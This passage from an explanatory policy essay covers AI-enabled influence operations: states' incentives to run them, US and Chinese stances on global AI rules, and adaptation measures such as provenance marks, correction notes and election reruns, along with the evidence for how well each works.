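States that complain about influence operations also run them. OpenAI has linked operations to Russia, China and Iran, and Reuters reported in 2024 that the American military had used fake accounts during the pandemic to discredit a Chinese vaccine in the Philippines. That campaign would have broken the disclosure rule only if AI had run the accounts, but it would have broken the coordination rule either way.

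Two rivals might both be better off if neither manipulated the other's population, yet each may gain by cheating. A government that cares only about the immediate gain will cheat if:

benefit of the operation > chance of proof × penalty

If investigators can prove one operation in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the benefit of an operation to deter it. Governments rarely impose such penalties on a powerful state, so better attribution would deter as much as harsher punishment. This calculation ignores the loss of trust from being caught, which matters more to a country that depends on allies than to one already under sanctions.

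Rivals also want protection from different things. Democracies mainly fear foreigners who pose as citizens. The governments behind the information-security codes fear open foreign reporting as well, because it can reach people they have tried to keep uninformed. They would gain less than democracies from a ban on fake accounts alone, and would probably ask for limits on open criticism in return, which a democracy could not accept.

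The United States, which hosts most of the leading AI developers, opposes binding global rules. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his country rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. A month later, in its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), the United States presented AI as a way to strengthen confidence in arms control and promised to lead in the technology. An executive order in June 2026 added security measures but rejected "overly burdensome regulation", according to *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, an opinion article in the Mail & Guardian. The United States still supported a UN resolution on digital security in its *Explanation of vote* at the 2025 General Assembly, but insisted that the new UN forum must not add exorbitant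 costs.

China says it wants global rules made through the United Nations. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, a statement of principles, opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs. But OpenAI later found evidence that Chinese law enforcement was running large covert campaigns against dissidents. According to the Mail & Guardian article, Beijing also has strategic reasons to resist rules shaped elsewhere.

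The article argues that distrust is a reason to have verified international standards. Verification works for tests of public models, because each country could repeat them itself. It works less well for covert operations, because a government would have to show inspectors the agencies it most wants to keep secret. A coalition of willing countries could regulate its own platforms without agreement from Russia or China.

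### Preparing societies for manipulation

A country can also prepare for manipulation without any agreement. Bernardi and colleagues call this adaptation, which means reducing the harm that an AI capability does without changing the capability or who has it. They compare it to road safety, where speed limits and public campaigns helped reduce pedestrian deaths in Britain. They group the measures by the stage at which they act:

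- Avoidance makes manipulation harder or more costly. A country could make election interference a crime, or platforms could ask users to prove they are human.
- Defence makes an attempt less likely to mislead people. Examples are public awareness campaigns, provenance marks and notes that correct false posts.
- Remedy limits the damage after people have been misled. Officials could hold an open and impartial investigation or, in an extreme case, rerun the election.

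Bernardi and colleagues offer these as illustrations and do not claim that they work. The evidence for defence is mixed. In a trial that Andrew Guess and colleagues published in 2020, tips on spotting false news made Americans better at telling false headlines from mainstream ones, by 26.5 per cent in relative terms. The tips also made people slightly less willing to believe accurate headlines, and had no effect in a largely rural part of northern India. Because they taught people to judge headlines, they would not help much against an AI persona posing as a friendly neighbour.

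Correction notes can work but often appear late. On X, volunteers write notes beneath misleading posts, and a note is shown if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a note cut reposts by nearly half after it appeared. Over a post's whole life the reduction was little more than a tenth, because most of the sharing happened before the note appeared. A swarm of fake accounts could also try to vote on the notes, so this defence depends on keeping them out.

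The best evidence for remedies comes from elections that did not involve AI. Malawi's courts annulled the 2019 presidential election because of widespread irregularities, and the president left office after losing the 2020 rerun. Romania also recovered from its annulled election. These cases show that a country can undo a corrupted vote if its judges are independent and its politicians obey their rulings. Bernardi and colleagues rightly advise caution, because a losing government could allege manipulation to get a second chance.

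Unlike a treaty, adaptation works against operators who would never sign one, and it still helps when they use a private copy of an open model. But it relies on the government to protect the public, so it fails if the government is the manipulator. It can also be slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and warn that some damage from AI might become permanent in the meantime. Measures that would still protect people from their own government, such as secure terms for judges and independent control of election dates, have to be in place before anyone wins power through manipulation.
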